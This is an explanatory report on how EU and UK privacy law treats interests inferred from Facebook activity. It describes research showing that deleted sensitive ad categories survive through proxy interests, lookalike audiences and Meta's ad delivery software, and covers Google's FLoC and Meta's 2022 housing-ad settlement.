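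The court said that a company's purpose does not matter, which makes it difficult to classify data by how the company uses it. Under that approach, a supermarket that records purchases of sugar-free biscuits to restock its shelves would not be handling sensitive data, because it is not trying to find people with diabetes. Requiring a minimum probability that an inference is correct would also cause problems. It could exclude rare diseases, because even a good clue to a rare disease usually points to people who don't have it.

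Regulators have already disagreed about the simpler question of whether using a dating app reveals a person's sexuality. In October 2026, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported that a Microsoft subsidiary must pay a record fine over sensitive data from Grindr, a gay dating app.

### The EU's separate ban on sensitive ad targeting

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, forbids platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR. The ban applies even if the user explicitly consents, whereas the GDPR allows companies to use such data with explicit consent.

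Profiling means using software to evaluate things about a person, and the GDPR's definition specifically includes their interests, so choosing an audience by interest label easily qualifies as profiling. The remaining question is whether the label is sensitive data. Article 26(3) uses Article 9's definition, so the court's broad reading of that definition should apply here too.

The ban has covered the largest platforms since August 2023. It led LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, to stop letting advertisers in the EU target people by the groups they had joined. LinkedIn made the change in June 2024, after campaigners complained that membership of a group could reveal a sensitive trait. People join LinkedIn groups for various reasons, just as they receive Facebook's interest labels for various reasons.

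### Why enforcement has been slow

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most GDPR investigations of Meta because the company's European headquarters is in Ireland. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems chairs, filed a complaint about Facebook on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, ordered the Irish commission to carry out new investigations. Mondaq's *EU court affirms authority of EDPB* reports that the investigations had to determine whether the companies processed sensitive data under Article 9 and met their obligations.

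The Irish commission refused and sued the board. In January 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed the lawsuit, ruling that the board may order a national regulator to investigate further, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog's case against EU data board* (2025). Almost seven years had passed since the original complaint, and noyb said that case was back at "square one" and that a final decision would take years.

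Business Recorder reported in February 2026 that the Irish commission had fined big technology companies more than €4 billion under the GDPR since 2020 but had collected only €17.5 million, less than 0.5 per cent. Companies had gone to court to challenge the results of all but two of its completed investigations.

Schrems had more success by suing Meta himself, though his case took 11 years. Austria's Supreme Court gave its final judgment on 26 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court gives one man total access to his Meta data*. noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025) reports that Meta must not process his sensitive data together with other data unless one of Article 9's exceptions applies. The court rejected Meta's arguments that it did not collect such data intentionally and could not separate it from the rest. This is the winning side's account, but it is consistent with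 a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court.

The Austrian court also ordered Meta to give Schrems all his personal data by the end of 2025, with the source, recipients and purpose of each item. If Meta complied fully, Schrems could learn which action produced each of his interest labels, which users could almost never learn from Facebook's short explanations. He received €500 in damages, but the legal costs exceeded €200,000, so few people are likely to bring a similar case without an organisation's support.

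### A proposal to leave out inferred traits

In November 2025, a leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws, showed that the European Commission was considering a much narrower version of Article 9. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) explains that Article 9's extra protection would have applied only to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait.

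Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* gives the example of someone who writes "I am Muslim". The law would still have protected that statement, but it would no longer have protected a pattern of visits to a health clinic or a political website. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, described a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and notices that an employee is visiting a clinic at lunchtime. The company could have kept a record of its guess about the employee's health and considered it when deciding on promotions.

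For Facebook, the change would have made the distinction between interests and traits a legal one. A religion typed into a profile would have remained sensitive data, while a "Judaism" label inferred from page likes would probably have become ordinary data. The GDPR still gives ordinary data some protection, but companies can sometimes use it without explicit consent.

The Commission dropped the idea before publishing its proposal later that month. Anu Talus, who chaired the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The published version did add new conditions under which companies may process sensitive data, including one for developing AI, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*.

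The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The member states and the European Parliament will next negotiate a final text with the Commission's help. Until they agree, the existing Article 9 and the court's broad reading of it remain in force.

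### O'Carroll v Meta in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 9, when it left the EU. British courts may consider the EU court's rulings on inferred traits but do not have to follow them, because all three came after Brexit. The Digital Services Act does not apply in the UK.

In the best-known British case, Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner, sued Meta in 2022. She had noticed in 2017 that Facebook was showing her ads about babies and motherhood before she had told people in her private life that she was pregnant. Her case relied on everyone's right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, rather than on the rules for sensitive data. Unlike Article 9, this right applies whether or not an interest reveals a sensitive trait, so it would cover "Watches" as well as "Pregnancy".

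Meta argued that its ads were not direct marketing because advertisers aimed them at groups of at least 100 people rather than at individuals. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, supported O'Carroll's view that targeted online advertising is direct marketing. It would be odd if a company could avoid the rule by sending the same message to 100 people, since firms have long posted the same leaflet to many addresses.

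The two sides settled in March 2025, shortly before the trial. Meta agreed to stop using O'Carroll's personal data to target ads at her, but it continued to reject her claims. A settlement binds only the parties that sign it, so other users did not gain the same right. They could still make the same objection and cite the regulator's opinion.

Six months later, Meta announced that British users would be able to pay for ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram, from £2.99 a month on the web. People who do not pay still see personalised ads.

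## Does deleting a sensitive category remove the group behind it?

After Meta deletes a sensitive category, advertisers can usually still reach many of the people in it. Members of the group tend to share other interests that advertisers can still target, and Meta's software can find similar people without using a category. Most of the evidence comes from outside experiments, since Meta has never published a full list of the options it deleted.

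### What Facebook removed, and why

Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, list Facebook's removals up to March 2024. These were the main ones:

| Date | What Facebook removed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 5,000 options, nearly all from exclusion only | Advertisers could still aim ads at most of these groups |
| March 2019 | Age, gender, postcode and categories linked to protected groups, for housing, job and credit ads | Other ads could still use them |
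| August 2020 | Ethnic affinity segments | Interests such as "African-American culture" |
| January 2022 | Options about health, ethnicity, politics, religion and sexual orientation | Interests with neutral names |
| March 2024 | More options on sensitive topics | Interests with neutral names |

The 2018 change stopped advertisers from hiding ads from people interested in "Passover" or "Islamic Culture". Facebook said that minimising abuse mattered more than preserving legitimate uses. Advertisers could still aim ads at those people, according to Quartz's *Facebook is nixing more than 5,000 ad targeting options*, so a landlord who can no longer exclude one religious group can get much the same result by targeting another.

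In 2019, Facebook settled several lawsuits from civil rights groups by agreeing to sell housing, job and credit ads through a separate tool with fewer targeting options. Advertisers using this tool cannot select an area with a radius of less than 15 miles, because a neighbourhood can stand in for race.

Facebook denied that it removed the segments in 2020 because of misuse, Social Media Today reported. The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020) notes that the announcement came a week after its reporters asked about a health care job ad. The ad targeted people under 55 with an African American affinity, a combination that federal law forbids for job ads. But a week is a short time for such a decision, and a Facebook employee tweeted that he had fought for three years to get the segments removed. The Markup's reporting may have hastened a change that staff were already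 discussing.

*Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021) announced the largest removal, in which Meta would delete options that people "may perceive as sensitive", including "Chemotherapy", "same-sex marriage" and "Catholic Church". Chen said that civil rights experts and policymakers wanted the company to prevent abuse. ZDNet's *Facebook to remove some ad targeting functions by January* reports that Meta still maintained that these options reflected people's interactions with content, not their personal attributes. Most existing campaigns could keep using the deleted options until 17 March 2022.

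Meta made further cuts in 2025, when it ended exclusions and merged many interests, but those changes affected harmless topics as well.

### Who loses when a category disappears?

Deleting a category can take away a cheap way for charities and minority groups to find people. Chen acknowledged that targeting helps non-profits reach likely supporters. The 2022 removals included "Lung cancer awareness" and "World Diabetes Day", the latter of which a small diabetes charity would have had good reason to use.

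Drug companies also had good reason to use such labels. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite an investigation that found them advertising cancer treatments to people interested in "National Breast Cancer Awareness Month". To remove the labels for only one kind of advertiser, Meta would have had to check who each advertiser was, which it already did to some extent for political ads.

Large advertisers can replace a deleted option more easily than small ones. A national campaign can buy data about voters and upload a list of names, while someone running for a town council probably can't. Facebook made a similar argument in 2018 to defend political advertising, saying a ban would favour incumbents and candidates with "deep pockets".

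When Facebook deletes an interest, users also stop seeing it in their ad preferences and in the explanations beside ads. A person who wants no ads based on their politics can no longer switch off a political label, and has to guess which hobbies and television shows advertisers are using instead.

The privacy group EPIC argued in *Facebook to Limit Ad Targeting for ‘Sensitive’ Characteristics* (2021) that the removals fell "well short" because Facebook would continue to target ads using personal data.

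### From "African American" to "African-American culture"

When Facebook retired the ethnic affinity segments, it encouraged advertisers to use options about language or culture instead, and many did. The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021) examined ads that a paid panel of Facebook users received between March and July 2021. One ad for Family Dollar, a discount chain, targeted people interested in "Coupons" and "Discount stores", but also "Black History month", "Afrocentrism" and several Black fraternities and sororities.

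None of the ads the reporters found appeared to break civil rights law. Some came from public health departments, which may have had a good reason to reach Black users. Another, from the bedding company MyPillow, was aimed at people interested in "African-American culture" and had 3,700 likes. When the reporters asked about it, the company said it had no such ads and told them "you're lying".

Zang's *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* compared the deleted segments with similar-sounding interests that remained. North Carolina's voter records include each voter's race, so Zang used them to upload lists of Black, white, Asian and Hispanic voters to Facebook. Zang then used the ad-planning tool to estimate how many people on each list fell under a given targeting option.

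An advertiser who wanted a mostly Black audience was better off with the interest Facebook kept, "African-American Culture", than with the segment it removed, "African American (US)". In January 2020, the segment covered 43% of the Black voters and 39% of the white voters, so it barely distinguished between them. A year later, the interest covered 37% of the Black voters but only 8% of the white voters. The segment reached about 150,000 Black and 428,000 white voters in the state, while the interest reached 142,000 and 109,000.

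The result was the opposite for Hispanic voters. The deleted segment had reached more than twice as many Hispanic voters as other voters, while "Hispanic American Culture" reached 5,800 Hispanic voters and 16,000 others. The deletion therefore made Hispanic voters harder to single out with a named option. These figures cover one state, and Facebook's estimates are rough, but the differences are too large to be rounding errors.

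### Measuring a proxy without reading its name

"African-American culture" is an obvious proxy. To find less obvious ones, Sapiezynski and colleagues studied the 22,479 accounts that ran political ads in the United States in the month before the November 2022 midterm elections. These accounts had used 19,167 targeting options to choose audiences (14,662 interests, 4,236 demographic criteria and 269 behaviours). The team chose political ads because Facebook publishes targeting data only for ads on politics and social issues.

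Their main way of measuring skew works like this:

1. They obtained voter records from seven southern states where voters state their race.
2. They drew random samples of two million Democrats, two million Republicans, and two million voters from each of three groups: white, Black and Hispanic.
3. They uploaded each sample to Facebook and asked the ad tool how many of its members an ad could reach.
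4. They added one interest at a time and asked again, which gave the share of each sample with that interest.
5. They compared the shares for two groups, A and B:

skew = (share of A − share of B) ÷ (share of A + share of B)

The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the interest is equally common in both groups. The researchers could get the figures they needed from Facebook without running an ad. Facebook estimated that 111,374 of 903,884 Republicans (12.3%) and 43,085 of 822,108 Democrats (5.2%) had an interest in the musician Ted Nugent, so Republicans were more than twice as likely to have it. The skew is (12.3 − 5.2) ÷ (12.3 + 5.2), or about 0.40.

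Applying the same formula to Zang's figures for white and Black voters gives −0.05 for the deleted segment and −0.64 for the interest that remained.

The researchers' other method needs no voter records. For each interest, they used Audience Insights to find the pages that people with that interest liked most, then looked up those pages' websites in a database of political skew. The database scores a website by whether Democrats or Republicans link to it more often on Twitter. The researchers gave each interest the average score of its websites.

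The two methods agreed moderately well, with a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some pages were too popular to reveal much about anyone, such as Walmart's, which appeared for 90% of all interests. Ignoring the four most common websites raised the correlation to 0.66. The second method is therefore a rough substitute in countries without public voter records, and the team used the first for its main results.

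### What political advertisers chose

No interest separated two groups perfectly. Most were about equally common among Democrats and Republicans, but many were much more common among Black or Hispanic users than among white users. The table below shows some of the interests advertisers spent the most on. A positive party figure means an interest skews Republican, and a positive race figure means it skews white rather than Black.

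| Interest | Spent to include, $ million | Spent to exclude, $ million | Party skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Joe Rogan (podcast host) | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Kid Rock (musician) | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Ted Nugent (musician) | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Duck Dynasty (reality show) | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| African-American literature | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.34 | −0.63 |
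| Black-ish (sitcom) | 1.3 | 0.0 | −0.41 | −0.69 |
| The Shade Room (celebrity news) | 1.2 | 0.0 | −0.74 | −0.88 |

A skew of −0.88 means that Black users were about 16 times as likely as white users to have the interest "The Shade Room".

To compare the parties, the researchers used a list from WhoTargetsMe, a non-profit that had labelled 7,926 of the advertisers by hand. Of all the interests that Republican-leaning accounts used, 46.7% were Republican-skewed ones they chose to include, and 9.6% were Democratic-skewed ones. Democratic-leaning accounts used about 50% more Democratic-skewed interests than Republican-skewed ones. They spent a median of $14,696 per Democratic-skewed interest and $1,387 per Republican-skewed one. The interests they used to exclude people were mostly Republican-skewed.

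Sapiezynski and colleagues conclude that advertisers on both sides got around Facebook's restrictions. The evidence that these advertisers used skewed interests is strong, but the evidence for why they did is weaker. The study has no comparable data from before January 2022, so it can't show that advertisers switched to proxies because of the removals. Russian operatives had already used interests such as "Malcolm X" to reach Black Americans in 2016, when the ethnic segments were still available. An ad about gun laws might also target "Hunting" because of its subject. Skew explained only 19% of the variation in how the two parties divided their spending on the interests they included.

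Adding up the dollar figures would exaggerate the total, because Facebook reports how much an advertiser spent on ads that used a given interest, and the same money can count towards every interest in an order. Even so, the most likely reason to spend $3 million on ads that exclude Ted Nugent's fans is to avoid paying to reach people who would vote for the other side.

### "The Breakfast Club (movie)"

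A label can single out a group even if it is wrong about what the group likes. Facebook offered an interest called "The Breakfast Club (movie)", after the 1985 film, and Sapiezynski and colleagues found that most of the people assigned to it were Black. They suspect that Facebook's software had linked listeners of a radio show with the same name to the film.

In an invented example, 1,000 people have the label, 900 of them listen to the radio show and have no interest in the film, and 800 of the 1,000 are Black. The label is wrong about the film for at least 90% of them, yet an advertiser using it to reach Black people would be right 80% of the time. A label's accuracy about the subject it names is therefore a poor test of whether it is sensitive.

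A reviewer reading the category names would not catch this one, because it names an old film about school detention. A user who found it in their ad preferences would probably dismiss it as a harmless mistake. The researchers noticed the problem because they measured who had the label.

### Why ordinary likes reveal sensitive traits

Proxies exist because tastes differ between groups, and a computer can combine many slight differences. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel demonstrated this in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), using the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers who had also filled in profiles and questionnaires.

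Kosinski and colleagues started with a table that had a row for each user and a column for each of about 56,000 things users had liked. They shrank it with singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a large table as the product of three smaller ones. One scores each user on a set of components, another scores each like on the same components, and the third gives each component's importance. Keeping only the most important components preserves the main patterns and discards much of the noise. They kept 100, so each user was described by 100 numbers instead of about 56,000 mostly blank cells.

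They then used regression to find how much weight to give each number so that the weighted sum best predicted a trait. They fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the users and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every user had been in the test group once.

Given one Black and one white user, the model correctly told which was which 95% of the time. The figure was 93% for a man and a woman, 88% for a gay and a straight man, and 85% for a Democrat and a Republican. In each pair, exactly one person had the trait. Picking gay men out of the whole population would produce many more errors, because they are a small share of it.

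Few of these predictions depended on likes that directly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, such as one supporting gay marriage. If Facebook had deleted every such page, the model would still have had weaker clues about nearly everyone.

Weak clues can add up. Suppose 5% of users belong to a group, and five pages are each twice as popular among them as among other people. Someone who likes one of the pages has about a 10% chance of belonging. If the clues are independent, liking all five multiplies the odds by 32, from 1 to 19 to 32 to 19, which is a 63% chance. Deleting one page lowers the chance to 46%, still about nine times the 5% average. Real clues overlap, so the chance would rise more slowly, but Facebook has far more than five pages to draw on.

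### Google's test of groups without names

In 2021, Google tried to check unnamed groups of users for sensitive traits. It was testing Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), a Chrome browser system meant to let advertisers reach people by interest without tracking individuals across websites. Chrome turned the websites a person had visited in the past week into a short code and put people with similar codes into a cohort of at least 2,000. It shared only the cohort's number with websites.

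Google's staff had a list of sensitive kinds of website, such as medical and religious ones. For each cohort, they compared how often its members visited each kind with how often Chrome users overall did. If 5% of all users visited sites about a certain illness but 20% of a cohort did, the cohort's number could reveal something about its members' health. Google blocked 792 of the 33,872 cohorts in its trial for this reason, or about 2.3%.

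This test looked at websites, so it could miss traits with no matching kind of site. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warned that cohorts could still correspond to race or income. Alex Berke and Dan Calacci later rebuilt the system using browsing records from more than 90,000 American devices. In 2022, they reported that browsing differed between racial groups, but they found no significant risk that the cohorts would reveal a user's race or income. They also found that sequences of weekly cohort numbers could identify more than 95% of users after four weeks. Grouping people by behaviour does not always sort them by a sensitive trait, so each system has to be tested.

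Google dropped FLoC in January 2022 and proposed Topics, in which the browser chose from a few hundred subjects that people had named and checked in advance. Named subjects are easier for users to understand and for reviewers to screen. In October 2025, Google announced that it would end Topics too, after deciding to keep the tracking cookies that both systems were meant to replace.

### Lookalike audiences that ignore race and gender

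The 2019 civil rights settlement also changed lookalike audiences. For housing, job and credit ads, the software could no longer use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or postcode. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether this made the audiences less skewed. They uploaded lists of 10,000 voters with a known make-up, built both kinds of audience from each list, and showed both the same plain ad for Google's search engine. When the list was of women, 96.1% of the people who were shown the ad were women in the ordinary version, compared with 91.2% in the version that ignored gender.

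Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the team measured how far each audience overlapped with lists of Black and white voters. An ordinary audience built from Black voters included 61% of the Black list and 16% of the white one. The special version, which left out the sensitive fields, included 62% and 12%, so removing those fields had not reduced the racial skew. The researchers argued that the remaining data contained enough clues to reproduce the missing fields, and did not accuse Facebook of building the tool wrongly.

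Zang found similar skews in 2020 and 2021. In one test, Facebook estimated that an ad could reach 299,000 people from a list of a million Black voters. Excluding a lookalike audience built from other Black voters reduced that estimate by 139,000, while the same exclusion reduced the estimate for a list of a million white voters by only 17,000. Black voters therefore made up about 89% of the people excluded across the two lists. When Zang built the lookalike audience from Black voters with typically Black names in mostly Black postcodes, their share rose to 94%.

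An employer could use such a tool without intending to discriminate. Sapiezynski and colleagues uploaded the email addresses of Facebook employees, as a company might to find similar job candidates. The resulting special audience consisted largely of men aged 25 to 34.

### The 2022 settlement with the US government

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 over housing ads and settled the same day. It objected to the options advertisers could choose, the lookalike tools, and the software that decides who sees an ad. The options included "Hijab Fashion" and "Hispanic Culture", according to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Settles Lawsuit Stemming from HUD Discrimination Complaint*.

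Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Its advertising brought in that much about every 25 seconds in early 2024. More importantly, Meta agreed to build software that makes the people who see a housing ad more like the people the advertiser allowed to see it.

Meta called this the Variance Reduction System. While an ad is running, the software compares each group's share of the ad's views with the share expected from the whole permitted audience:

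variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |expected share − actual share|

If men and women should each receive 50% of the views, but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. The software then raises or lowers Meta's bids on the advertiser's behalf for different users. Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes. Reducing a racial skew requires some information about race, which Meta tried to do without in Special Ad Audiences.

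For ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance at 10% or less in 91.7% of ads for gender and 81.0% for race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* identifies several weaknesses in this target. The target counts views rather than people, so if 60 women and 40 men have each seen an ad once, showing it again to 20 of the men would balance the views without reaching anyone new. It also counts every ad equally. If 92 ads with 1,000 views each met the limit and eight ads with a million views each did not, Meta would meet the gender target even though 99% of the views came from the skewed ads.

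The researchers tested Meta's system by running pairs of identical ads, one with the correction and one without. The correction reduced the variance, but the corrected ads reached fewer people for the same money. Splitting an ad's budget between demographic groups reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method.

Meta also chooses and pays the outside reviewer, with the government's consent, and supplies the figures behind the calculations the reviewer checks. Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. It is unclear what has happened to the system since then.

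Another limit, which matters more for ordinary ads, is that the correction aims to match the audience the advertiser allowed. If an advertiser limited an ad to fans of The Shade Room, that audience would already be mostly Black, and the software would treat this mix as the correct balance.

### When Meta's software picks the audience

Ad delivery can skew an ad's audience even if nobody chooses a proxy. In their 2019 tests, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed two job ads to the same special audience, which was balanced by age and gender. The ad for jobs in artificial intelligence went mostly to young men, and the one for supermarket jobs went mostly to middle-aged women, because Facebook's software delivered each ad based on predictions of who would respond.

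Such predictions matter more in 2026 because advertisers now control less of the audience. A feature that Meta launched on 19 October lets them say which age group and gender each picture or video suits. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders* that they can use it only if the campaign is open to all genders and to ages from 25 or younger up to 65. Meta has not explained how much weight its software gives to these choices. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* that the company has also told some advertisers they will lose the ability to choose where their ads appear.

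With fewer settings, advertisers have fewer ways to discriminate deliberately. A landlord who can't exclude people by interest would have to find another method, such as putting a message in the ad's picture. But Meta's software can still stop showing an ad to a group that clicks on it less often, and people in that group then miss the flat or the job just as if the advertiser had excluded them.

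### Is a nameless group safer?

An unnamed group is safer from people who would search for it. Someone who wanted to find gay people in Saudi Arabia could type "Homosexuality", but would have no reason to choose cluster (125, 72, 153) unless they already knew who was in it.

Deleting a sensitive category does not protect the group if advertisers can describe it by example. An advertiser could upload a list of gay customers and ask for similar people, which would serve the same purpose as the category without using a sensitive word that a filter could block.

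Groups without names are also harder for outsiders to inspect. Journalists found most of the scandals of 2017 to 2020 by reading category names. Audits that don't depend on names need a list of people whose traits are known, such as American voter records, which are unusually detailed. TikTok and Twitter did not let advertisers match people by postal address, so Sapiezynski and colleagues could not easily repeat their study there. Missing data also limits audits of Google. *Into the Unknown* (2026) measures the gender skew of Google ads using the company's own guesses about users, so it has to leave out everyone whose gender Google lists as unknown.

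Meta could do this work much more easily. Sapiezynski and colleagues recommend that platforms measure the skew of every option, whatever its name, remove the strong proxies, and let outsiders check the results. Platforms could test numbered clusters the same way. The test would require data on race, religion or health for at least a sample of users, which the EU's rules on sensitive data make difficult to collect without consent.

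Deciding what to delete would also be hard. Removing the interest "The Shade Room" would stop campaigns from using it as a proxy for race, but it would also stop the company from using it to advertise to its own readers. Advertisers can also combine options that are harmless on their own. The 19,167 criteria in the 2022 study form about 184 million pairs, so a platform would do better to measure the audience of each ad order than to approve every combination in advance. More simply, the researchers suggest limiting political ads to a short list of safe options, such as broad location, and requiring consent for anything more.

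Google still relies on rules about which subjects advertisers can target. In November 2026 it added a line to its advertising policy that forbids targeting people by their interest in anything its ad network prohibits. *Google Ads Prohibits Targeting Users Based On Prohibited Content Interests* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the prohibited categories, which include counterfeit goods, dangerous products and content that promotes hatred. The rule would clearly apply to an advertiser who chose people interested in counterfeit watches. It would be much harder to enforce if software found the same people from their past clicks, because the ad order would contain no reference to counterfeits.
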